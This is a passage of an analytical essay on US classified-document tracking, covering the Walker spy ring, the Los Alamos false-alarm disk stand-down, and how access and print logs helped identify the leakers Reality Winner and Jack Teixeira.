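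An inventory every 90 days would have revealed the loss of Copy 155 by the end of February 1978, even if Kampiles had taken it on the last day of November. He had already delivered the first section by then and was still in Athens, so the CIA might not have stopped the sale. But it would have known more than five months earlier that the satellite's secrets might have leaked, and it could have started its search with the 65 or so people who worked in the Operations Center and those who had recently left. With an annual inventory, the loss could have gone unnoticed until the following autumn.

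Neither would have helped much against Zavali's next plan. He wanted Kampiles to return to Athens twice a year with more secrets, and advised him to buy a 35 mm camera to photograph the documents, which would have left the originals in their files.

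## The 1990s decision to stop tracking most classified documents

By the 1990s many offices had photocopiers, fax machines and modems, which gave spies easier ways to copy a document than the camera Zavali recommended. In 1993 the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence asked a ten-member panel, the Joint Security Commission, to design a simpler, more uniform and cheaper security system. The panel concluded in its report of 28 February 1994 that most document tracking was a waste of money.

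Recommendation 52 was to end internal tracking, inventories and periodic inspections of classified documents, and to let contractors routinely keep documents after their contracts ended. Recommendation 53 was to stop recording the destruction of each item. Both covered classified documents in general, although most of the commission's evidence concerned Secret documents held by private companies.

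### The commission's case

The Defense Department required its contractors, but not its own offices, to account for every Secret document individually. An engineer at an aircraft company might have had to sign for a report that a Pentagon officer could keep in a safe without entering it in a register. The Energy Department and the CIA did not require individual accounting from their contractors.

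The commission's main figure for the burden of tracking came from one major contractor, which estimated that a single classified document took 98 minutes of handling a year. The commission did not explain how the company measured this or which tasks it included. *Information Security*, a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), says that one Northrop plant in California had about 221,000 Secret documents in September 1986. At 98 minutes each, handling them would have taken about 180 people working full-time, so the estimate may be high for a large collection, or it may include work that would have continued without any tracking rule.

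An informal survey suggested that contractors could cut their document-control staff by about 40 per cent if they no longer had to track every Secret document precisely. The commission did not report how many companies answered, and those that did had a reason to want the rule removed. Some saving is plausible, since companies would have stopped taking inventories and recording internal transfers. But most would have kept a basic document library, and if 60 per cent of the staff were still needed, much of the 98 minutes would probably have remained.

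Inspections added to the cost. One contractor said that government inspectors spent 480 hours at its five facilities in 1992 and 1,423 hours in 1993, even though it had 38 per cent fewer staff by then. The commission had little chance of totalling these costs, because agencies did not record what they spent on security. Its chairman told senators on 3 March 1994 that no one knew how much the country paid for security, in a hearing published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Security Commission* (1995).

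Some senior officials told the commission that they knew of no case in which document accountability had led investigators to a spy. They were speaking from memory rather than from a review of cases, but their claim fits the Kampiles case, in which his own letter exposed him. The commission also heard that long inquiries into missing documents always concluded that someone had "inadvertently destroyed" them. That consistency makes it hard to justify paying for more inquiries, but it is poor evidence that nobody had stolen anything, since investigators would presumably have reached the same conclusion about a document that a spy had taken home.

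The commission's one useful comparison was between companies that tracked Secret documents and government offices that did not. It found no evidence that the lack of tracking had led to more compromises in the offices. However, it gave no count of compromises for either group, and an office without a register is less likely to notice a missing document. The offices could have lost more documents than the companies while reporting fewer.

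The commission's argument about copying doesn't depend on statistics. In its example, someone copies 100 documents at midday, and the counts before and after are both correct. The commission applied the same reasoning to destruction records, because an employee could keep a copy and then have the original destroyed with all the right signatures.

This is correct, but the commission went further and said there was "no value" in the count. A count can still reveal that someone has taken an original, and the chairman described that kind of theft to senators. He said the government was spending too much on protection against Russian agents climbing the fence at two in the morning, and too little on protection against the employee who stuffs documents into a briefcase, walks out the front door and sells them. Kampiles had done much the same, using a coat instead of a briefcase.

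The commission wanted to rely more on the trustworthiness of staff, and the chairman suggested moving some of the money spent on counting industry's Secret documents into personnel security. He pointed out that people with clearances had done the most damage to national security over the previous 20 years. The FBI had arrested one of them, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, the week before. All of those people had passed vetting, so this is as fair a criticism of vetting as it is of fences and locks.

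### The Walker ring and the cipher keys

A real version of the midday example had already happened in the US Navy, and it lasted more than 17 years. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher material to the Soviet Union in 1967 or 1968, and the FBI did not arrest him until May 1985. The facts come mainly from *United States of America v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth* (Boochever, 1988), an appeal court opinion on a Navy radioman who was Walker's friend and recruit.

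The Navy's cipher systems had two components. The logic was a mathematical formula built into the machine. The keying material, which came as cards, tapes or printed lists, altered the machine's settings and changed every day. At Whitworth's trial, a witness quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Case Jury Gets Look at Military Secrets Scrambler* said that having both would let the Soviets listen freely to US communications.

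One short key list could therefore expose a large volume of messages, and Boochever wrote that the Navy kept this material under "rigid custodial standards". The Navy's system probably resembled the Army's, which *Control of Cryptomaterial*, an undated instruction booklet from the US Army Signal School, describes. Each registered item had its own number, and each unit that held such items had a numbered account. A commander appointed the custodian in written orders. The custodian reported transfers, holdings and destruction to an issuing office, which kept records for all the accounts it supplied. Before leaving, a custodian had to inventory everything with the successor and wait for the issuing office or the Army's central office to clear the account. The CIA had no comparable system for its ordinary Top Secret documents until it built its central database.

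These checks did not stop Whitworth, who agreed in 1974 to rejoin the Navy and steal for Walker. He was the custodian at several posts. On the supply ship *Niagara Falls* in 1978 and 1979, he was responsible for a large amount of cipher material used by a number of ships. He photographed what he held, so the originals remained available for any inventory, and it was his job to produce them.

The court's account lists 19 deliveries to Walker between April 1976 and June 1983, and payments to Whitworth totaling $332,000. The payments include $10,000 for a van in which Whitworth photographed cipher material in the car park of a naval air station. When the Soviets complained that some pictures of messages were out of focus, he photographed the messages again from copies he had kept after retiring, which no register could have listed.

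Stealing the originals would have been much less useful. According to USNI News (2014), Walker first offered the Soviets a list of the following month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine. If the Navy had found that list missing, it could have changed the settings before the month began, making the list worthless. Strict accounting therefore probably prevented the theft of originals, but a spy could easily make copies instead. The official markings even helped Walker sell the list, because the Soviets compared them with those on papers from another spy to confirm that it was genuine.

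None of the inventories exposed the ring. Whitworth wrote four anonymous letters to the FBI in 1984, offering to help break it in return for immunity, but he backed out without identifying himself. Walker's former wife Barbara, who had known about the spying almost from the start, reported him that November. Navy captain Esmond Smith's *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997) cites a KGB defector who said that Walker's material had enabled the Soviets to decipher more than a million messages.

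The evidence for the copying argument is strong, but sources disagree somewhat about whether the method or the people applying it failed. Army major Laura Heath studied one of the compromised systems, the broadcasts that carried orders to ships at sea. According to her thesis abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009), the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying "even in theory". Captain Smith, however, believed the handling procedures would have protected the keys adequately if everyone had followed them.

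The van gives his view some support, because a surprise check at the right moment might have caught Whitworth if he was taking originals out to the car park. But he could also have photographed them in a locked room where he was allowed to be. Any spy breaks the rules, so saying that a procedure would have worked if the spies had complied is a weak defence of it. Heath's explanation is more convincing for the inventories, although she also blamed the number of people with access and the cursory investigations of staff. The commission later wanted to rely on controls like those investigations.

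The custody records may have been more useful after the arrests. If the Navy knew which accounts Whitworth had held and when, it could list the keys he might have sold, but it could not tell from the records which messages the Soviets had intercepted and deciphered. A month after the arrests, the head of the Navy, Admiral James Watkins, said the Navy had the problem "bounded", but Captain Smith writes that this confidence lasted only until the defector's account in July.

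### A second person in the room

After Walker's arrest, the Navy stopped allowing anyone to be alone with its cipher keys, according to a former Navy communicator who commented on a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005). The comment is weak evidence of when and why the Navy adopted the rule, but the rule itself is well established. Staff had to store keys that required "two-person integrity" so that no one, including the custodian, could reach them alone. One way is to fit a safe with two locks and divide the staff into two groups that each know only one combination. At every change of watch, the incoming supervisor and a witness also had to check all the cipher material together.

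This rule addresses the weakness Whitworth exploited, because a second person can see the camera. To photograph a key list, he would have needed a colleague who was careless or willing to join him.

The amount of protection depends on how the pairs form. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cleared sailors would agree to spy. If the Navy paired sailors at random, about 1 pair in a million would consist of two willing spies. But Walker approached his best friend, his brother and his son, and two members of a ring like that could try to get assigned to the same watch. The Navy would have to rotate the pairs to keep such pairs rare.

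The rule is also hard to staff, because two people have to be available for a job that one could do. The former communicator remembered it as a scheduling nightmare. A camera can do some of the same monitoring. In 1986 a civilian clerk named Allen was photocopying Secret papers at a Navy communication centre and passing them to Philippine intelligence officers. He confessed after seeing a videotape of himself hiding documents in his pockets, according to a case summary by DHRA, a Defense Department personnel agency.

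The commission knew that two-person rules were meant to deter copying as well as removal, yet it approved of the Director of Central Intelligence's recent decision to drop one, which saved staff on some contracts. It also dismissed the rule requiring two people to be present when a document was destroyed as an illusion of security. It may have been right about cost for most documents. But if copying is the main threat, a second person is one of the few measures that helps deter it, and the commission's own argument was a reason to keep the rule for a small number of the most damaging secrets.

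### The Energy Department drops its controls

The Energy Department had begun to abandon its registers before the commission met. In 1988 it ordered its laboratories and contractors to check every Secret document they held. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, finished in June 1990 with more than 12,000 of its roughly 600,000 Secret documents unaccounted for, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (1991). This was about 1 in 50, or about 180 times the rate that Santa Fe Operations had reported for Secret documents in 1953.

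At Livermore, 108 groups kept records, most of them on one of seven computer systems and the rest mainly on index cards. GAO's auditors found that one custodian had entered document numbers with extra, missing or incorrect characters. Such errors make a document on the shelf look missing. By January 1991 the laboratory had accounted for about 2,000 of the missing documents. Officials believed that poor records explained the rest, but nobody had assessed the potential harm if they were wrong.

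The department's inspectors had missed the problem in May 1990, a month before Livermore reported its result, when they examined about 1,200 documents there and found none missing. A random sample of that size should have included about 24 missing ones. The inspectors had checked every document in some tiny collections but only 30 in a collection of more than 16,000, and most of the losses were in the larger collections.

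The department could have responded with better records, and Livermore was building a central database. In 1992, though, the department stopped requiring most controls on Secret documents, and it did the same for Top Secret ones in 1998. The main changes appear in Wells (2000), in *Nuclear Security*, testimony to Congress by a GAO director:

| Minimum requirement | Secret, 1988 | Secret, from 1992 | Top Secret, 1988 | Top Secret, from 1998 |
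|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every 3 years | None | Every 6 months | None |
| Register entry | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Unique document number | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copy number | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Receipts within a site | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Receipts between sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permission to copy | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The department loosened its Top Secret controls in stages. In 1995 it halved the frequency of inventories and dropped both copy numbers and the end-of-day check that everything was back in storage. In 1998 it dropped the Top Secret control officer and the record of who had access. It had never required a sign-out sheet showing who took a document from storage, even in 1988.

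Officials told GAO that they wanted contractors across the government to follow the same rules, and that the controls no longer suited offices with computers, copiers and fax machines. They did not mention the Livermore inventory, but it had taken two years and turned up thousands of unexplained gaps, which probably made the system harder to defend.

These were minimum requirements, and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, exceeded them by keeping a full register of its Top Secret documents. But in June 2000, Livermore formally tracked only about 5,000 of its roughly one million classified documents, according to *Control of Classified Weapons Data at the National Weapons Laboratories* (2000), a review by the Energy Department's Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance.

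The commission's recommendations made slower progress. In August 1999, more than five years after the report, a directive to carry out most of them was still awaiting White House approval. The directive would end routine tracking except where other controls were too weak, and it would let each agency head decide how to destroy documents. The recommendation on contractors had already taken effect in a limited form. Contractors could keep Secret material for two years after a contract ended, unless the agency objected.

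The government never went as far as the commission had proposed. The contractor rule in force in July 2026 still makes per-copy accounting the default for Top Secret material. The Energy Department also partly reversed its decision, and GAO reported in August 2001 that the department had recently strengthened its protection of Top Secret documents.

### Where strict accounting survived

According to Wells, the Energy Department kept the old requirements for documents from special access programmes, cryptographic material and NATO documents. He did not explain why, but each kind has features that make tracking more worthwhile.

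A special access programme restricts a secret, such as a new weapon, to a list of approved people. The commission's chairman told senators that these programmes could often write their own security rules, so a general relaxation did not bind them. A register is also easier to keep when there are few readers. The military programmes had kept their two-person rule after the intelligence agencies dropped theirs, and the commission complained that programme managers continued to add requirements without regard to cost.

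Cryptographic keys are the clearest case for strict accounting, even after Walker. A key list is small, it can expose far more information than it contains, and it expires on a known date. Most importantly, the value of detecting a loss depends heavily on whether anyone can still limit the damage, and with keys the holder can. An office can't quickly change its submarines when a report on them disappears, but if it discovers that next month's key list is missing, it can issue a new one and make the missing list useless.

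The United States presumably could not relax the rules for NATO documents on its own, because allied governments had shared secrets on the understanding that everyone would protect them to the same standard. The collections were also small enough to check, as the CIA's complete NATO inventory of 1982 suggests.

*The Communications Security Material System*, a Marine Corps University paper, found that the old cipher rules had caused many problems for the Marines in the Gulf War of 1990–91 and fewer for the Army, whose procedures were different. The paper recommended a more flexible programme.

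The services nevertheless kept formal accounts for their keys. *EKMS-1E* (2017), the Navy's manual for managing them, applies to every numbered account in the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, and warns that departing from its procedures could lead to prosecution under the espionage laws. Separate two-person rules cover sealed authentication material, which people use to prove that an order is genuine. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), an inspection checklist for Defense Department sites, directs inspectors to check for either a custodian appointed in writing or a named person who has signed for the keys.

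### Deterrence and damage assessment

The officials knew of no spy identified through document accountability. That is evidence about how well it caught spies, but it is almost no evidence about deterrence, because anyone a register had deterred would never have become a spy for them to identify.

The Energy Department's inspectors argued in 2000 that stronger accounting, combined with limits on copiers and data-transfer devices, would deter unauthorised acts and make them easier to detect, but they offered no measurements either. They also accepted that an insider could copy a registered document, and reported that most of the department's sites had few measures to prevent this.

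There was better evidence that dropping the registers had made investigations harder. Without formal accounting, sites could not tell whether a document was missing or had been destroyed, who had seen it or who was responsible for it. In March 1999 the directors of the three weapons laboratories asked the department to restore accounting for documents containing Secret and Top Secret nuclear weapons data. They said counterintelligence reviews had become much harder because it was no longer feasible to work out exactly who had had access to particular design information.

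This request deserves more weight than the contractors' complaints to the commission, because the directors' own staff would have to do the extra work. But the directors mostly wanted to know who had read the documents. The old system had recorded both where each copy was and who had opened it, and the department had dropped both records together. If investigators suspect that China has obtained the design of a warhead, they can start from a list of everyone who has opened the file, but an inventory showing that every copy is in its safe will not help them much.

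The inspectors recommended restoring formal accounting as part of a stricter system that included a two-person rule for computer media holding large amounts of information. Before they reported, the department had ordered its sites to start tracking media that contained collections of weapons design and testing data, after Los Alamos lost track of some hard drives.

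## The Los Alamos disks that never existed

The lost hard drives were the second scandal at Los Alamos in two years. In 1999 the government had investigated Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, as a suspected spy, and his case continued until September 2000, when he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling nuclear secrets. On 7 May 2000, staff noticed that two hard drives were missing from a vault. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, whose job includes disabling terrorists' nuclear devices. Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards and held information that could have helped a hostile country design a nuclear weapon. Both turned up on 16 June behind a photocopier in the same secure area.

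Baker and Hamilton (2000), two former members of Congress who reviewed the case in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, could not establish who had moved the drives or when. The drives had been unaccounted for since at least 7 May, and quite possibly since January. Senior managers heard nothing until 1 June, although the rules required a report within eight hours. Some employees defended the delay by saying that the drives might have been at another laboratory for an exercise. Nobody ruled that out until 30 May, though a sign-out sheet could have settled the question in minutes.

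The drives, each small enough to carry out in a pocket, were classified only as Secret, and the department had stopped requiring registers for Secret documents in 1992. Baker and Hamilton did not dispute the classification, but they argued that so much sensitive data in one small object was more dangerous than the same data in separate documents. They recommended bar codes for disks, sign-out procedures for vaults, and encryption. Their argument helps explain why tracking came back for disks and not for most paper.

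### Bar codes, custodians and inventories

The department brought back item-by-item tracking for the most sensitive removable media, such as computer disks, CDs and removable hard drives. GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) defines these as media that hold Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data classified as Secret, or certain other especially sensitive material. A custodian issued each item a bar-code label and entered the label's number in a database. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos under contract, required an inventory at least once a year and a report of anything missing.

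The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, described the register in testimony published in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). At its peak, the laboratory had more than 80,000 registered items in 733 rooms, and about 4,500 employees had direct access to them. Many custodians did the job part-time and had no training specific to removable media. The laboratory had no standard database, so an item could drop out of the records when it moved from one group to another. The CIA's separate registers had failed in much the same way.

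By autumn 2002, one of the inventories had revealed that a classified hard drive was missing, according to *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. POGO's sources alleged that the laboratory told headquarters only that "media" was missing, to make the loss seem less serious.

In December 2003 the laboratory lost track of ten disks. Officials thought staff had destroyed them as planned without logging the destruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. Eight of the disks apparently held budget and personnel information. The university stopped work with classified disks while employees retrained, and a spokesman expected the halt to last about two weeks.

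Ten items out of 80,000 is 1 in 8,000, close to the 1 in 9,000 that Santa Fe Operations reported for Secret documents in 1953. If nothing else was missing, Los Alamos was tracking its disks about as well as its predecessors had tracked paper. In March 2004 the laboratory found that someone had destroyed another disk without the right paperwork, and staff reported it properly.

### From two missing disks to a national halt

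During an inventory on 7 July 2004, staff could not find two more disks. They began searching over 2,000 safes and vaults. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Nanos stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July, and on 16 July he extended the suspension to everything at the laboratory except critical activities.

Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham then ordered all the department's sites to stop work with such media from 26 July. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) gives the terms. Before restarting, each site had to count every item and put it under the control of a trained custodian, with a formal checkout process. It then had to repeat the count every week. The deputy secretary had to approve each restart personally.

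In August the nationwide count revealed another discrepancy, involving three electronic copies of a document at the Albuquerque office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons laboratories. The agency announced that it had asked the FBI for help (NNSA, 2004).

By then the press had reported that the two Los Alamos disks might never have existed. The department confirmed in January 2005 that they had not. Mason's *‘Missing’ top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed* quotes a memo in which the deputy secretary wrote that staff had entered bar codes "in anticipation of the creation of disks that were, in fact, not created". A separate FBI investigation had reached the same conclusion, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005).

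### How two labels became two missing disks

Nanos's testimony sets out the sequence of errors:

1. A custodian issued two bar-code labels and immediately entered their numbers in the database, before anyone had attached them to disks. This was against the rules.
2. Nobody made the disks. The employee who had received the labels did not realise that they had to be accounted for, and staff destroyed them without telling the custodian.
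3. In April 2004 the annual inventory should have revealed the discrepancy. The custodians did not carry it out properly but signed a record showing that everything was present, and their managers confirmed it.
4. In July staff looked for the two disks and could not find them.

The false record did more damage than the original mistake. It gave investigators written evidence that the disks had been there in April, so it looked as if someone had lost or taken them in the previous three months. Without that record, investigators would have first asked whether anyone had ever seen the disks. The laboratory acknowledged that it might then have solved the mystery quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. GAO describes the falsification as an attempt to cover up the error. It may also have been laziness, since Nanos said the custodians had signed without taking an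 inventory.

The original mistake is easy to prevent. A custodian can enter a number only after its label is on a disk, or can enter it as "issued but not used" and require the employee to return the label or confirm its use within a few days. Either way, the register would not list a disk until somebody had seen it.

### What the stand-down cost

There are two official estimates, and they differ by a factor of three. GAO breaks them down as follows:

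| Cost | Laboratory's estimate | NNSA's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for research programmes | $74 million | $196 million |
| Support, such as administration | $23 million | $154 million |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | $24 million | $20 million |
| Total | $121 million | $370 million |

Most of the difference comes from how the laboratory and NNSA treated groups that had partly returned to work. In GAO's example, a group's pay comes to $10,000 a day, and its riskiest work accounts for a tenth of that. If only that work was still suspended, the laboratory counted $1,000 a day and NNSA counted the full $10,000. NNSA also added a full share of overheads, whereas the laboratory counted support staff only while their own work was suspended.

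GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how employees spent their time. NNSA knew its figure was too high. The laboratory's figure was probably too low, and including a full share of support costs would have raised it to about $155 million. Neither estimate explicitly included the later cost of project delays or of fixing the problems that employees found during the stand-down.

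These figures mostly measure pay for people who were still working, but on other tasks. They reviewed procedures, retrained and identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, some of which presumably needed fixing anyway. There were also real losses. For example, the laboratory cancelled a training session for international nuclear inspectors, and some inspectors went into the field without it.

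The disks also account for only part of the cost, because Nanos was responding to the laser accident and a rise in safety and security incidents as well. Costs at other sites are a better guide to the cost of the false alarm, because those sites stopped only their work with removable media. They reported a total of $13.2 million, mainly for counting items, entering them in databases, destroying unused ones, writing procedures and training staff. Most sites estimated their costs. Almost all resumed work within six weeks.

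### False alarms and the response to them

Every register produces false alarms, and their cost depends mainly on the response. Suppose 1 in 10,000 entries is wrong in a way that makes an item look missing. A first full count of 80,000 items would then produce eight false alarms:

80,000 × 1/10,000 = 8.

If two people could resolve each alarm in a week, resolving them all would take 16 person-weeks. If each alarm stopped work across the country, the register would quickly cost more than most of the secrets it protected were worth. In 1953, Santa Fe Operations kept its factories running while it searched for 840 documents.

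But an organisation can't assume an alarm is false. Nanos had a signed inventory showing that two missing disks existed, and they might have contained weapon designs. Pete Domenici, the New Mexico senator who chaired the subcommittee that funded the laboratory, compared the case to a false positive in a medical test. He said it was better to learn that the inventory was wrong than that the disks were missing, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004).

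Even so, some parts of the response were more useful than others. Stopping people from moving disks makes a count more reliable, because no disk can move from a room not yet searched to one already searched. But halting unrelated laboratory work does almost nothing to find a disk, so only the safety problems could justify the wider halt. A cheaper first step would have been to look for independent evidence that the disks had ever existed, such as a file written to them or a person who had used them.

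### When people are afraid to report a loss

Baker and Hamilton had warned in 2000 that harsh penalties would make security worse. They wanted to end the department's "zero tolerance" policy so that employees could report mistakes without fearing excessive punishment. They expected people who might face prison for a security error to stop volunteering information about lapses. One employee told them that after managers encouraged reports of violations a few years earlier, the number reported shot up and officials started "coming after us". Another suggested an amnesty, with a reasonable administrative penalty, as the way to learn the truth about the hard drives.

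This evidence comes from two meetings with employees who were angry about the investigation, so it is a poor measure of how many people were hiding mistakes. But the reasoning is sound and particularly relevant to inventories, because the custodian who counts the items is often the person who will be in trouble if one is missing. A custodian who discovers that an item is missing can report it and face an investigation, or sign the sheet and hope the item turns up.

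In 2004, Los Alamos suspended 19 employees during the investigation of the disks, and later dismissed three and suspended four without pay. NNSA cut the university's management fee from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, even though it knew by then that no disks were missing. It cited weak control of classified material, which was a real problem. But the university had learned that a bad inventory result could cost it millions of dollars.

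Punishing the false signatures is easier to defend. A register is useless if custodians can invent inventory results, so a laboratory has to treat a false signature more seriously than a lost disk. Los Alamos officials told GAO that the July case differed from earlier ones because employees had ignored procedures and tried to hide the loss. Work across the laboratory did not stop over the disk that staff had properly reported in March. But the stand-down affected thousands of people who had signed nothing false, and they may have concluded that any missing disk could halt all work.

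In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the chairman of the committee's investigations panel said that employees who uncovered procurement fraud and theft at the lab later suffered retaliation.

### Fewer disks in fewer hands

After the stand-down, Los Alamos improved its tracking and greatly reduced the number of items it had to track. It moved all its accountable media into 20 central libraries, with 14 smaller ones near where people used them. About 40 full-time custodians took over the collection and worked for the security division rather than for the scientists who needed the disks. They checked items out to trained borrowers and counted them daily, although NNSA allowed weekly counts from February 2005. Inspectors also made unannounced inventories.

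Nanos described the change from 4,500 people with direct access to 40 custodians as a reduction of more than 99 per cent. Employees could still borrow disks, so that figure overstates how much harder it became to misuse one, but the laboratory could now find out who had each disk. Network Computing's *Los Alamos Launches Monitoring System* (2005) describes a web-based system, still a pilot in January 2005, that recorded each handover and let staff look up the borrower.

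Reducing the number of disks was probably more important. After the losses in late 2003, the laboratory had already cut the total from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 by moving information to secure networks and destroying the disks. The stand-down reduced it further, to 20,074 by 4 March 2005. Nanos wanted fewer than 2,000 by the end of the 2006 financial year, while other officials gave GAO a target of under 5,000. At the same assumed error rate of 1 in 10,000, a full count of 2,000 disks would produce a false alarm about once in every five counts, compared with about eight false alarms in each count of 80,000. There would also be fewer disks to steal, and custodians could check each one more often.

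To get there, the laboratory planned to replace stand-alone classified computers with terminals connected to central servers. Users would have no disks to remove and could not copy information onto one at their desks. Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that this would significantly reduce both accidental and deliberate mishandling. Unlike an inventory, it makes unauthorised copying harder, so it addresses the problem the Joint Security Commission had cited against registers. But one server may hold what used to be on thousands of disks, so a person with too much access to it could do far more harm.

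There is limited evidence of how well the changes worked. Nanos said in March 2005 that the early signs were good, but the last library had opened less than two months before, and he was defending an expensive decision. More useful evidence came in 2006, when a contractor's employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). The laboratory had already destroyed most of its disks by then.

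The lab's director later announced a ban on portable storage devices in classified computing areas, a temporary halt to scanning classified documents, and more than 100 random searches a day (Fox News, 2015). These measures suggest that officials had become more worried about people making new copies than about losing track of the remaining disks.

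## Access logs and the search for a leaker

Moving secrets from disks to central servers, as Los Alamos planned to do, leaves fewer objects to count and makes it easier to keep an access log. A server handles every request for a file and can record each one as it happens. Each entry in the log describes an action rather than a copy.

An access log entry typically includes the account, the file, the action, the time and the computer. Opening a report creates one entry, and printing it creates another, usually with the printer and the number of pages. An entry for a download may include the file's size and destination, and one for writing to removable media, such as a USB drive, may include the drive's serial number.

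If someone makes an extra copy on a monitored computer, the log records it even though the original never moved. The 100 documents copied at midday in the Joint Security Commission's example would leave 100 entries. With a single query, investigators can also list everything an account has opened, whereas searching by person was impractical with paper cover sheets. But the log doesn't record what someone does with printed pages, because that happens outside the computer system.

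### What makes a log trustworthy

A log entry identifies an account, which identifies a person only if nobody else uses that account. If ten administrators share a password, the log can't narrow the search to fewer than ten people. At Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts, members of an intelligence unit signed an agreement accepting responsibility for anything that happened under their access card or password. The U.S. Department of Justice attached the agreement to its *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) in the case against one of those members, Jack Teixeira.

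The log also has to cover every system that holds the information and every route by which a file can leave. If a site records who opens a report but not who prints it, investigators can't tell the one person who printed it from the 50 who only read it.

Users must be unable to alter the log. This is hardest to ensure for system administrators, because their job may give them control of the machine that stores the log. The usual solution is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that other people run.

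Someone has to compare the access log with what each person's job requires, or write software that does. Otherwise the log is useful only once an investigator has a reason to open it.

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes changes to a log visible. Each entry gets a hash, like the one that confirms a stored file is unchanged, but its calculation also includes the previous entry's hash. In the simplified example below, each event has a number. Adding that number to the previous hash, multiplying by 7 and keeping the last two digits gives the new hash.

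| Entry | Event | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, user A opens report 52 | 12 | 7 × (0 + 12) = 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 09:16, user A prints report 52 | 35 | 7 × (84 + 35) = 833 | 33 |
| 3 | 09:40, user B opens report 52 | 20 | 7 × (33 + 20) = 371 | 71 |

If someone changes entry 2 to show that user A opened the report again instead of printing it, the event's number might become 31. The second hash is then 05, because 7 × (84 + 31) = 805, and the third is 75, because 7 × (5 + 20) = 175. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 75 instead of 71 and knows that somebody has changed the log. Deleting entry 2 would also change the last hash, to 28.

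Real systems apply a much stronger function, such as SHA-256, to the full text of each entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 hash. But anyone who can edit the log can also recalculate its hashes, so the organisation has to keep a recent hash somewhere the log's administrators can't reach. The chain also protects only what the system recorded, so if the print server never logged a job, every hash will be correct even though the entry is missing.

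### Six people who printed a report

Officials in the 1990s knew of no case in which document accountability had exposed a spy, but in 2017 a print log helped expose a leaker, Reality Winner, within days. Winner was a contractor at a Georgia site of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

*Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), by an FBI agent, gives the sequence of events. Winner printed a Top Secret report on about 9 May, four days after the agency issued it, and mailed it to a news outlet. On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency about a planned story and provided a copy. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. The agency checked who had opened the report and found that six people had printed it. It then examined their desk computers and found that only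 Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. The agency told the FBI on 1 June, and Winner confessed on 3 June.

The creases led investigators to check who had printed the report. If the outlet had quoted the report without handing over a copy, the agency would have had to consider everyone who had opened it. The report was also less than four weeks old, which probably kept the list short.

The log narrowed the list to six people, and the emails that singled out Winner were weak evidence. They were a request for a podcast transcript and a confirmation, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*. Any of the other five might innocently have sent the same request and would then have looked just as guilty. Winner's confession confirmed that she was the leaker.

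Much of the public argument was about whether The Intercept had exposed its source by sharing a copy of the leaked document that carried tiny identifying dots from the printer. According to Fortune (2017), the traces on the source's work computer were a far bigger giveaway.

Logging did not keep the report secret. The print job had been in the log for three weeks before anyone had a reason to look for it. Winner told Garrick that she had no need to know what was in the report, so restricting it to people whose work required it could have prevented her from accessing it.

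### The airman who searched for "leak"

Teixeira maintained computers for the intelligence unit at Otis and posted classified information to a group on Discord, a chat platform. He first posted typed text, and from about January 2023 he also posted photographs of documents. News of the leak broke around 6 April 2023, and the FBI arrested him a week later.

In *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint*, another FBI agent, Lueckenhoff (2023), describes how the FBI identified him without relying on the logs. On 10 April a member of the group told the FBI that the person posting called himself Jack, seemed to live in Massachusetts and claimed to be in the Air National Guard. Two days later Discord provided the name and address on his billing records.

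The logs then supported the identification. Teixeira had opened one of the leaked documents in February, about a day before the group member reposted the information elsewhere. On 6 April, as the story broke, he had searched classified reporting for the word "leak".

The logs might have been enough without the group member, because Teixeira had leaked so many documents. If a network has 100,000 users and each document attracts 1,000 of them at random, about ten people will have opened both of any two leaked documents:

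100,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10.

With a third document, the expected number falls to 0.1, so anyone who had opened all three would stand out. Real readers share interests, so the list would shrink more slowly. But investigators had images of dozens of documents to compare, whereas in Winner's case they had one report.

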